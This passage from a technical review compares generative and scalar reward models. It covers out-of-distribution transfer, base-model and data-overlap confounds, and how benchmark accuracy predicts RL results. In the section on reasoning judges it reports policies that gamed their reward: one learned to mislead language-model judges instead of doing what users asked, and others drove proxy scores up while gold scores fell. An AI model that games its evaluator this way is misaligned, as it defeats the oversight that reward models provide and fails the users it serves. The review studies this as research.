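Wang and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO). With the baseline reward models, oracle scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores rose. With GRAM, both rose. In length-corrected comparisons with a reference system, judged by GPT-4, the policy won 3.1% of the time before PPO, 4.1% after PPO with a regularized discriminative model, 5.8% with the plain generative model and 11.1% with GRAM. The discriminative model had been the most accurate of the three reward models on familiar preference data and the least accurate on RewardBench, so the order of the policies matched OOD accuracy rather than ID accuracy.

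The comparison between the plain generative model and the discriminative one is less conclusive than GRAM's result. Their difference of 1.7 points could be chance, since AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts. The models also compute reward differently. The generative model gives the probability that a response beats the policy's own most likely response, whereas the discriminative model gives an absolute score. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding improvement over a reference response makes PPO more stable. A developer could get a similar reward from the discriminative model by subtracting the reference response's score.

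### Comparing responses and scoring them

In *RRC* (August 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues, including several of GRAM's developers, trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative models were much better at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but brought only marginal gains when used to score responses in reinforcement learning. The ranking comparison is not fully matched, because the generative models also learned from the annotators' written explanations.

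The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering. The reward models also have 8 billion parameters, and they saw only the policy's final answers.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
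| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins against other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

When verdict probabilities serve as rewards, the generative model beats the scalar model on the first two benchmarks and loses on the other three. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the generative model beats the scalar model on all five, though by less than a point on AlpacaEval 2 (31.4 against 30.5).

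Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how a generative judge is trained and how it is used. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, ideally one that reflects how much better it is than the others, but the judge is trained only to pick the better of two responses. The probability of its verdict measures confidence, so it can be 99% whether the chosen response is slightly better or far better.

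Written reasoning pushes the judge's probabilities closer to 0 or 1, because the analysis usually determines the verdict before the judge generates the verdict token. In a generative model that judged one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Suppose a judge compares eight sampled responses with a reference, and five get a probability near 1 and three near 0. GRPO then gives each of the five an advantage of +0.72 and each of the three −1.21, so it reinforces the best response no more than the fifth best.

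The remedy is to use the judge only for comparisons and count wins. In the first version, the judge compares every sampled response with every other, and each win adds 0.1 to the winner's reward. If the judge ranks all eight responses consistently, the best has seven wins and an advantage of +1.43, while the fifth best has three wins and an advantage of −0.20. When the verdicts form a cycle, an algorithm accepts the most lopsided votes first and discards those that conflict with them. The other version compares each response with eight anchor responses that a fixed reference policy generated in advance.

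Extra computation doesn't explain the ranking method's gains. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge queries as the ranking method. The probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while the ranking method reached 36.4% using wins against other samples and 35.8% using wins against anchors.

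They also argue that win counts preserve the size of quality differences, but this is only partly true. When eight responses are in a consistent order, their rewards are evenly spaced, even if the best is far better than the next. Wins against anchors can reflect the size of differences, because two responses of similar quality will beat nearly the same anchors. This may be why the anchor version usually does better. However, responses that beat every anchor all get the same reward.

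The experiments don't include a scalar model whose scores are converted to ranks, though sorting eight scores takes almost no compute and would give the same evenly spaced rewards. Ranks also limit how much a policy can gain from one absurdly high score, which could help any reward model. The results therefore show that ranking suits generative models better than verdict probabilities do, but part of their final lead over scalar models may come from the ranks themselves. The results also provide little evidence about over-optimization, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the version that an outside judge rated best on validation prompts, which would hide any later decline.

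### Policies trained with LatentRM and its baselines

For the LatentRM paper, Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each of four reward models, using 100 steps of GRPO with four responses per prompt. They then used Qwen3.7-plus to compare LatentRM's policy with the others on 200 prompts from each of their five in-distribution test sets, correcting for length.

| Opponent of LatentRM's policy | LatentRM's win rate |
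|---|---|
| Base policy, before reinforcement learning | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Policy trained with the generative model | 51.5% |
| Policy trained with the multitask hybrid | 52.0% |

With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. LatentRM's policy is clearly better than the base policy and the scalar-trained one, but its leads over the other two trained policies could be due to chance. Among the four trained policies, it also produced the shortest responses, so longer responses don't explain its leads.

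Lee and colleagues didn't compare the scalar-trained and generative-trained policies with each other, but each policy's results against LatentRM give an indirect estimate if win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model. LatentRM's log-odds of winning are 0.34 against the scalar-trained policy and 0.06 against the generative-trained one. The difference of 0.28 implies that the generative-trained policy would beat the scalar-trained one in about 57% of comparisons. This estimate is rough because a judge's preferences can form cycles and the researchers trained each policy once.

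If the estimate is right, the generative model has the advantage under the shift that optimization creates. The prompts came from familiar sources, and the scalar model ranked existing responses to such prompts more accurately, so the generative model's advantage would have appeared only once a policy began to adapt to the reward. The input format could still explain this advantage, because the generative model scores a whole list of responses together, which suits an algorithm that compares responses within a group.

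Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar-trained policy suffered from over-optimization, since it did worse against LatentRM's policy than the base policy did. That difference is only 1.6 points, which is within the noise. A single measurement after 100 steps also can't show whether the policy improved and then declined or never improved.

Direct comparisons are rare. *SHE* (2025), a paper on relevance in e-commerce search, compares reinforcement learning with each type of reward model using macro F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes. The scalar reward model led to a score of 77.31 and the generative one to 77.66, while the baseline without either scored 77.04. On a test set of 13,000 samples, the 0.35-point difference between the two reward models could be due to chance.

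### When reasoning judges raise the wrong score

Results from longer training are less reassuring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave the score directly, while others first wrote an analysis in the style of the gold judge. All the trained judges were generative, so the experiment isolates the effect of written reasoning and does not test reward models with a linear head.

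Every policy trained with a direct-score judge eventually got nearly perfect rewards from that judge while its gold score fell. Larger judges only delayed this. The reasoning judges trained with the gold judge's analyses produced policies whose gold scores kept rising. Agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses would not have predicted the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a direct-score judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion reached 85.9, but only the reasoning judge led to high gold scores. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, trained by reinforcement learning without those analyses, reached 85.1, and its policies failed like those of the direct-score judges.

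When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the policy with the highest gold scores, they found that it had learned to mislead language-model judges instead of doing what users asked. It also got very high scores from GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. One possible explanation for the high gold scores is that judges trained on the gold judge's analyses inherit some of its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits a trained judge can also exploit the gold judge.

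This matters for the RRC and LatentRM results, because language models judged the chat responses in both. The danger is probably smaller for LatentRM, because its policies trained for only 100 steps, and the rapid rise in gold scores in the experiments by Liu and colleagues began after about 700 steps. Human ratings of the final responses would be a better check than a stronger language model judge.

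### How well benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Two generative judges with almost the same benchmark scores can have opposite effects in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a specialized reasoning judge. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and a human-preference test. When each judge was used to train the same policy, rewards rose steadily, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

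Lai and colleagues connect the collapse to bad reasons for correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. If a judge picks the right response because it has bullet points, a policy can exploit that judge by writing more bullet points. Lai and colleagues report that agreement with the reference explanations strongly predicts training results, beyond what verdict accuracy predicts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily produce a better policy. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised chat scores mainly by making responses longer.

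Accuracy is a weak guide partly because it counts every error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy in which each response $y$ has its own raw value $z_y$, which determines its probability $\pi(y)$. During training, the value changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the response's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. Some errors even help. Suppose a mediocre response has probability 0.5 and a reward 0.1 above average, while an excellent one has probability 0.01 and a reward 0.8 above average. The mediocre response's value rises at a rate of 0.05 and the excellent one's at only 0.008, so the policy first concentrates on mediocrity. A reward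 model that underrates the mediocre response can speed up learning. Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that weight errors by their likely harm, and these usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and fail with another, so no single benchmark score can show how well it will work in training. Benchmarks that compare responses from one model, such as RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, come closer, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that scores on both correlate strongly with RLHF results. A generative model's lead on such a benchmark is a good reason to try it in training, but how much the policy benefits depends on how the developer turns verdicts into rewards. Accuracy on fixed responses is also a poor predictor of collapse under longer optimization.

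## Base-model size and pretraining knowledge as rival explanations

Published rankings of reward models often compare a generative model built on one base model with a scalar model built on another. If the generative model's base is larger or encodes more knowledge, the generative model can do better on unfamiliar data even if its design doesn't help. Even when the two models share a base, the generative one may do better because it still uses what the base learned in pretraining, not because of what it learned from preference pairs.

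### How much the base model matters

J1 gives a good estimate of the effect of size, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same 22,000 pairs using the same method. The larger judge scored 9.3 points higher on RM-Bench (82.7% against 73.4%) and 13.7 points higher on PPE Correctness (72.9% against 59.2%). In the matched LatentRM experiments, the generative model was 5.6 points ahead of the scalar model on RM-Bench and 1.8 points behind on PPE Correctness. These gaps are smaller than those between the two J1 judges, so a difference in base models can easily hide the effect of the design or be mistaken for it.

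The two judges differed in Llama version as well as size, since the smaller one started from Llama 3.1 and the larger one from Llama 3.3. The version may matter a good deal. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar model from Llama 3.3 70B on an older NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, and it scored 77.3% on RM-Bench. NVIDIA's earlier scalar model, trained from Llama 3.1 70B on the same dataset, scored 70.7%. Other training details may have differed, but this gap between two scalar models is larger than the gap between the designs in the LatentRM experiments.

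A larger base also seems to help reasoning judges more than scalar models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a 70B scalar model on Skywork's preference data and compared it with Skywork's own 8B model. The larger model led by 3.5 points on RM-Bench and 2.6 on JudgeBench. J1's corresponding gains are 9.3 points on RM-Bench and 13.5 on JudgeBench, the latter averaged over both response orders. The comparison is loose because the training recipes differ. If the pattern is real, a matched comparison at 70B will favor generative models more than one at 8B. The GRAM experiments show no such pattern for judges that don't reason. Moving from 3B to 8B raised RewardBench accuracy by just over a point for both generative and discriminative models.

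### An unmatched comparison in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference contains about 40,000 human-labelled pairs on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on the same subsets of it, but from different base models. They started the scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tried the same base for the generative models without success. They concluded that their method needs a model that already reasons before it answers, so they switched to a 49-billion-parameter Llama derivative that NVIDIA had trained to reason.

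The table gives accuracies with one analysis per response.

| Training data | RM-Bench: scalar | RM-Bench: generative | JudgeBench: scalar | JudgeBench: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English subsets | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual subset | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The generative models in HelpSteer3 lead by 1.8 to 4.4 points on RM-Bench, despite having fewer parameters. But parameter count is a poor measure of the difference between their base models. Whitehouse and colleagues compared ordinary Llama models as judges with Llama models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. The reasoning versions scored 15.3 points higher on RM-Bench at 8B and 11.3 points higher at 70B, without any preference training. A gap that large between base models could more than account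 for the generative lead in HelpSteer3.

The section scores on RM-Bench also suggest that the base model is responsible. Averaged over the four training sets, the generative models score 10.9 points higher than the scalar models on mathematics and 8.1 higher on code, which are standard subjects in reasoning training, but 4.6 lower on chat and 1.0 lower on safety. Their mathematics scores also barely depend on the preference data, ranging from 91.2 to 92.7%, while those of the scalar models range from 74.1 to 84.5%. If the generative models' mathematical skill came from preference training, their scores should have varied more across training sets.

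A scalar head on the 49B reasoning model would have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. The failed attempt on the 70B model shows that this generative recipe depends on the base model's abilities in a way that the scalar recipe does not.

### What an untrained judge can already do

A judge that can solve a problem can grade responses to it without having learned how to grade them, by working out the answer and checking which response agrees. The natural control is a zero-shot judge with the same base model. The difference in accuracy between the trained judge and this control is what reward training added.

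Write $Z$ for the accuracy of the zero-shot judge, and $G$ and $D$ for those of the generative and discriminative models trained from the same base. The difference between the two trained models then splits into two parts:

$$G - D = (G - Z) + (Z - D)$$

The trained judge's lead over the scalar model is the sum of what training added to the judge and the lead the untrained judge already had. The table below gives both parts for the LatentRM experiments by Lee and colleagues. The pairwise accuracies in the in-distribution row are approximate because they were converted from rank correlations.

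| Test | Added by training ($G-Z$) | Untrained judge's lead ($Z-D$) | Generative lead ($G-D$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | +4.6 | −8.8 | −4.2 |
| RM-Bench | +3.5 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| PPE Correctness | −3.2 | +1.4 | −1.8 |

On RM-Bench, training produced more than half of the generative lead. On PPE Correctness, it turned a small lead into a deficit.

The same split applies to the change in the gap. On RM-Bench, the gap moves in the generative model's favor by 5.6 + 4.2 = 9.8 points. Training contributes 3.5 − 4.6 = −1.1 of these points, and the untrained judge contributes the other 10.9. The untrained judge would thus have shown an even larger "transfer advantage". Some of that is an artifact, since an untrained judge has never specialized in the training data and scores badly on it. But it also means that a large change in the gap does not prove that a generative model learned preferences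 in a more transferable form.

The untrained judge's lead over the scalar model depends heavily on whether the base model can solve the task. On PPE, the judge leads by 12.9 points in mathematics but trails by 10.9 on instruction following. On familiar general chat, reinforcement learning did not improve the judge's rank correlation, which went from 0.592 to 0.586. On familiar safety data, where developers' standards matter more than knowledge, the correlation rose from 0.496 to 0.758.

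In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, STaR-DPO trained on general chat was 4.1 points more accurate on RewardBench than the zero-shot reasoning judge, which is the base model prompted without further training. After training on mathematics and code, STaR-DPO led the Bradley-Terry model by more than 37 points on RewardBench's reasoning section, but only 10.6 of those points came from training the judge. The rest of the gap arose because the Bradley-Terry model scored below its prompted base model.

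A weakness of this control is that the zero-shot score depends on how the judge is prompted. On RewardBench, Mahan and colleagues' trained verdict-only model scored 18.3 points higher than an untrained judge that also gave only a verdict, but just 1.1 points higher than one that reasoned first. A fair control lets the untrained judge reason even if the trained model doesn't, because the control is meant to measure what the base model already knew.

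Models with general reasoning training are an even stricter control. The table compares J1 with the untrained Llama models and with the Llama models trained to imitate R1.

| Judge | RM-Bench, 8B | RM-Bench, 70B | PPE Correctness, 8B | PPE Correctness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 54.0 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama trained on R1's reasoning | 69.3 | 80.8 | 58.4 | 71.1 |
| J1 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 59.2 | 72.9 |

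J1 beats the untrained 8B judge by 19.4 points on RM-Bench but the 8B reasoning model by only 4.1. On PPE Correctness, its leads over the same two models are 4.5 and 0.8 points. Most of J1's gain on these two benchmarks apparently comes from learning to reason, which a model can also learn without training on preference pairs.

Some of the measured gain also comes from more consistent verdicts when the order of the two responses is swapped. Training raised the 8B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 32.3% to 42.0% when a verdict had to be correct in both orders, but only from 54.9% to 57.3% when accuracy was averaged over the two orders. The untrained judge scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, so training mainly reduced its position bias.

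### How a new head can damage pretrained features

If pretraining knowledge helps a generative reward model transfer, it should also help a scalar model trained from the same base. The scalar model benefits less, possibly because training with a new head overwrites some of that knowledge.

The new head $u$ starts with random weights. If the whole network trains, the Bradley-Terry loss also pushes the chosen response's hidden representation $h_{x,y^+}$ in the direction of $u$ and the rejected response's in the opposite direction. This direction is initially arbitrary, so the first steps can rearrange useful features to fit it. A verdict-token model avoids this problem because its read-out $U_A - U_B$ comes from pretraining.

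Suppose one coordinate of the representation is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the new head happens to give it a weight of −0.5. The model then ranks every pair backwards. Training can correct this by making the weight positive, which fixes the ranking for all inputs, or by flipping the coordinate only for inputs that resemble the training data. If training flips the coordinate for chat but not for mathematics, the model will rank chat responses correctly and mathematics solutions backwards, and the training data will contain no examples that reveal the mistake.

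In 2024, Yang, Ding and colleagues, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed a remedy. Their scalar model keeps the base model's output layer next to the reward head, and both read the same hidden representations. The loss combines the two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

In the version that worked best, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is lower when the output layer gives the chosen response a higher probability, so the representations must stay good enough to generate text. The weight $\alpha$ is only 0.01. The model still outputs an ordinary scalar score and needs no extra computation at inference.

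The Gemma 2B models were trained on Unified-Feedback, which the GRAM experiments later used. In the frozen version, only the head was trained. The first out-of-distribution test is HHH-Alignment, and the second is a set of human choices between chatbot answers to the MT-Bench questions.

| Training pairs | Scalar model | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
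| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| | Regularized | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| | Regularized | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| | Regularized | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The direct evidence that fine-tuning does damage comes from the models trained on 8,000 pairs, where ordinary fine-tuning beat frozen features by 3.9 points in distribution but lost by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment. This evidence is thin because HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs and the two versions are level on MT-Bench. With 40,000 or more training pairs, fine-tuning wins on all three tests, so whatever damage it does is smaller than the benefit of adapting the features.

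The evidence for regularization is stronger. With 400,000 training pairs, regularization adds 1.1 points in distribution, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. On RewardBench, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2 to 78.3%, mostly because the model's reasoning score rose from 57.9 to 82.5%. A scalar model can thus recover much of the transfer without generating text, which counts against the idea that scalar scoring is itself the obstacle.

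Yang and colleagues also tried regularizing on ordinary pretraining text instead of the chosen responses. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well, giving 79.2% on HHH-Alignment. Pretraining text contains no information about preferences, so the gain must come from protecting or sharpening general language features. With 40,000 pairs, pretraining text gave 74.5%, compared with 78.7% for the chosen responses, so in that case the model also seems to have learned something from the responses.

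The remedy doesn't always work. In the GRAM experiments, an added regularization loss slightly lowered the 3B discriminative model's score on RewardBench.

### Retained knowledge includes retained bias

Features that survive preference training retain the base model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used scalar reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models gave them to words about love and relationships. The base models' token probabilities show the same difference, even before instruction tuning.

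To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained scalar reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs, and even then models built on Qwen still differed from both.

These are all scalar models, and they evidently keep a lot of what they learned in pretraining, which complicates the idea that a new head erases it. Publicly released models trained with Yang and colleagues' regularization still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues say that attributing the gap to the regularization would require a targeted experiment, but the gap is what one would expect if protecting features also protects biases. They tested no generative models. A judge that keeps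 its pretrained output layer could inherit at least as much bias, and a benchmark of right and wrong answers would not reveal it.

### Separating the features from the head

A head-refit experiment can show whether a reward model's advantage lies in its hidden representations or in the head that reads them. The researcher freezes the representations of two models, trains a new head on each with the same labels, and compares the results. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran this experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* on a model that falls between generative and discriminative reward models. Their "decision model" has a Qwen3.8-27B backbone and a trained head that assigns probabilities to the options of a multiple-choice question. It reads an instruction, as a generative judge does, but writes no text. Its training data covered general decision-making and included no reward-model data.

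They report the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better. The scores are comparable only within a column.

| Features | Head | PPE | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | Original, calibrated | 0.179 | 0.328 | 0.157 | 0.212 |
| Decision model | New | 0.177 | 0.322 | 0.154 | 0.193 |
| Original Qwen3.8-27B | New | 0.198 | 0.366 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
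| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | Original, calibrated | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

When both models are given new heads, the decision model's features do better than the original Qwen features on three benchmarks and about equally well on RewardBench 2. On PPE, the original Qwen model scored 0.217 when its verdict tokens supplied the probabilities and 0.198 with a new head. Switching to the decision model's features, also with a new head, lowered the score to 0.177, so the head and the features each account for about half of the improvement.

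Training with an added head improved the features for a task outside the training data, so such training doesn't necessarily damage them. A new head on the same features also beat the pretrained verdict token, so the verdict token isn't always the better read-out. However, the new heads learned from up to 1,600 labelled examples from the benchmark that tested them, which gave them an in-distribution advantage that a deployed reward model would lack.

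The ranking against the scalar model is mixed. These are accuracies after each method received 100 labels for calibration:

| Benchmark | Decision model (27B) | Qwen3.8-27B, verdict token | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 73.5 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| JudgeBench | 78.0 | 70.8 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | 89.1 | 84.8 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 89.4 |

The scalar model has less than a third of the parameters, yet it beats the zero-shot verdict token on all four benchmarks and the decision model on two. It was trained on 26 million preference pairs, which can evidently make up for a smaller base. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the split to PPE and JudgeBench testing whether an answer is correct, while the other two benchmarks resemble the scalar model's training format. That distinction isn't clean, because RM-Bench also includes mathematics and code with right and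 wrong answers. Their version of PPE also puts scalar models at a disadvantage unrelated to knowledge, because it requires the probability that a single answer is correct, and Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts.

### Confound or mechanism

When two reward models are built on different base models, pretraining knowledge is a confound. HelpSteer3's generative models would probably have been strong in mathematics under many training recipes, so their lead is weak evidence about the generative design.

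Two reward models built on the same base start with the same knowledge, so that knowledge can explain the difference between them only if one uses it better. If so, reward models transfer by drawing on knowledge retained from pretraining. A reasoning judge can use hundreds of tokens to solve the problem, whereas a scalar model has to produce its score in one pass, from features that training may have skewed towards familiar data. The generative model should then have a large lead where the base can solve the task and little or none where it can't. The LatentRM results fit this explanation well for mathematics and instruction following. The hybrids fit it too, since a scalar head transfers much better when it is given a written analysis.

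In the LatentRM experiments, the untrained judge already beat the scalar model on both out-of-distribution benchmarks, and training then helped on one and hurt on the other. A skeptic could therefore object to the claim that generative reward models generalize better, because it suggests that they learn something from preference pairs that carries over to new data. For a developer, these results are a reason to prompt a capable model, but only a weak reason to train a generative reward model.

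For judges that reason, the evidence favors retained pretraining knowledge as the mechanism behind the generative advantage, at least on problems with checkable answers. The evidence is less clear for judges that output a verdict token without reasoning. GRAM's advantage was about the same at 3B and 8B, although the larger model presumably knows more, and Mahan and colleagues' untrained judge did poorly without written reasoning. Training generative and discriminative reward models from one model family at four or five sizes, and reporting the untrained judge's accuracy at each size, would test this directly. If retained knowledge is the mechanism, the generative models' lead should grow with the untrained judge's accuracy.

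## Data overlap, training-set size and inference compute as rival explanations

Two reward models with the same base model can score differently on a benchmark even if both designs transfer equally well. The gap can come from test data that overlaps with the training data, from one model training on far more preference pairs, or from the much larger amount of computation a reasoning judge usually uses for each verdict.

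### Overlap in prompts, writers and pretraining

Prompt overlap occurs when a benchmark repeats prompts from the preference data, sometimes along with the responses. It favors the model that has memorized its training pairs better. In most matched comparisons that is probably the scalar model, which tends to fit familiar preferences more closely. Overlap puts a zero-shot judge at a disadvantage because it was not trained on the preference pairs.

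Writer overlap occurs when the same language models wrote the responses in both datasets. A reward model can then learn to recognize which writer is usually better instead of which answer is better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that a linear head does this easily. The experiment trained a head to prefer human captions of images to a language model's captions of the same images. On Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of responses to images and text, this head picked the better response only 36% of the time. Heads trained on human captions paired with altered versions of human captions scored between 66% and 73%. The first head had apparently learned the differences in author, length and style, and it would have scored very well on a benchmark with the same two writers.

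Writer overlap should favor scalar models for the same reason that prompt overlap does, though a verdict-token model trains on the same pairs and could learn the same cue. A judge may also rate text higher when it resembles its own. When Lee and colleagues changed only the writer of the solutions, the generative verifier's lead did not grow, so unfamiliar writers don't always hurt scalar models more than generative ones.

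Pretraining overlap occurs when the base model has already seen a benchmark's problems, perhaps with solutions. This is a real possibility for RM-Bench, which takes problems from the public collections MATH and HumanEval, and for JudgeBench, which uses MMLU-Pro. Two reward models with the same base have seen the same problems in pretraining, but a reasoning judge can write out a remembered solution and compare the responses with it, so overlap probably favors reasoning judges. It is hard to detect because a remembered answer and a derived one lead to the same verdict. If the generative lead shrinks on problems written after the base model was trained, memory explains part of that lead.

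Wang and colleagues call RewardBench and HHH-Alignment out of distribution for GRAM, their generative reward model, which was trained on Unified-Feedback. Confirming this requires a prompt-by-prompt comparison, because a broad collection can draw on the same public sources as a benchmark. Still, prompt overlap is unlikely to explain their result. The generative and discriminative models were trained on the same 400,000 pairs. The discriminative model fit Unified-Feedback better, so repeated prompts should have helped it more, but it scored lower on both benchmarks.

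### Two measured cases of overlap

The best-known case of data overlap involves Skywork, a Chinese AI developer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained scalar models on only 80,000 preference pairs, and the 27-billion-parameter version took first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, then found that the training data overlapped with it. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) traces the overlap to a Magpie dataset, in which a language model writes both the prompts and the responses. Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained that model on some of the benchmark's prompts. If so, the prompts passed from the model's pretraining data into the preference data without anyone copying them from the benchmark.

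Skywork corrected the dataset by deleting 4,957 pairs that shared long runs of words with RewardBench prompts, which left 77,016, according to the dataset card reposted in 5radar's *Skywork Reward Preference 80K*. In a later evaluation by the same group, RewardBench scores rose after the correction, from 92.5 to 93.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3% for the larger one. Either the overlap had helped very little or other changes between the versions offset its removal.

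In the October 2026 study, Li and colleagues found that RLAIF-V, a set of preference pairs about images, overlaps with 326 of the 1,247 rows in VL-RewardBench. On those rows, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80%, while models not trained on it scored 60 to 64%. On the other 921 rows, the fine-tuned models' lead disappeared. The table shows this for two scalar models with the same 2-billion-parameter base.

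| Training | All rows | Clean rows |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on RLAIF-V | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| Linear head on altered captions | 70.9 | 74.7 |

Leaving out the overlapping rows turns the fine-tuned model's 2.6-point lead into a 2.0-point deficit, even though its own scores fall by less than a point. Those rows are harder than the rest for models that haven't seen them, so the effect is clear only in a comparison with such a model.

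Overlap raises a benchmark score by the share of overlapping rows times the gain on those rows. Here, 26% of the rows overlap and gain 16 to 20 points, which adds 4 to 5 points to the total score. That is as large as many of the published gaps between generative and scalar models. The fine-tuned models are all scalar, so this experiment shows how much overlap can raise a score, but not whether generative or scalar models gain more from it.

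### How far more data can take a scalar model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested whether better data could make up for the simplicity of a scalar model. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. All eight of their models use the plain Bradley-Terry loss and have at most 8 billion parameters.

The data went through two stages of curation. In the first, human annotators checked a small set of labels using search engines and language models. The researchers trained a reward model and tested it on the human-checked pairs. They then added eight similar pairs for each one the model got wrong, and one for each it got right with a probability of 0.9. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage was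 automatic and mostly kept pairs whose original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data and with at least one further check.

Curation mattered much more than quantity. After eight rounds, a model trained on the uncurated pairs averaged 72.2% over the benchmarks. Filtering the pairs raised the average to 74.2% without human guidance and 79.0% with it. Reversing the labels that the process had judged wrong and putting those pairs back raised it further, to 83.0%. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a preliminary run, a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

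The closest generative counterparts come from the Fast-Slow experiments by Wu and colleagues, who also started from Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Preference pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Fast-Slow, verdict token only | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Fast-Slow, with reasoning | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

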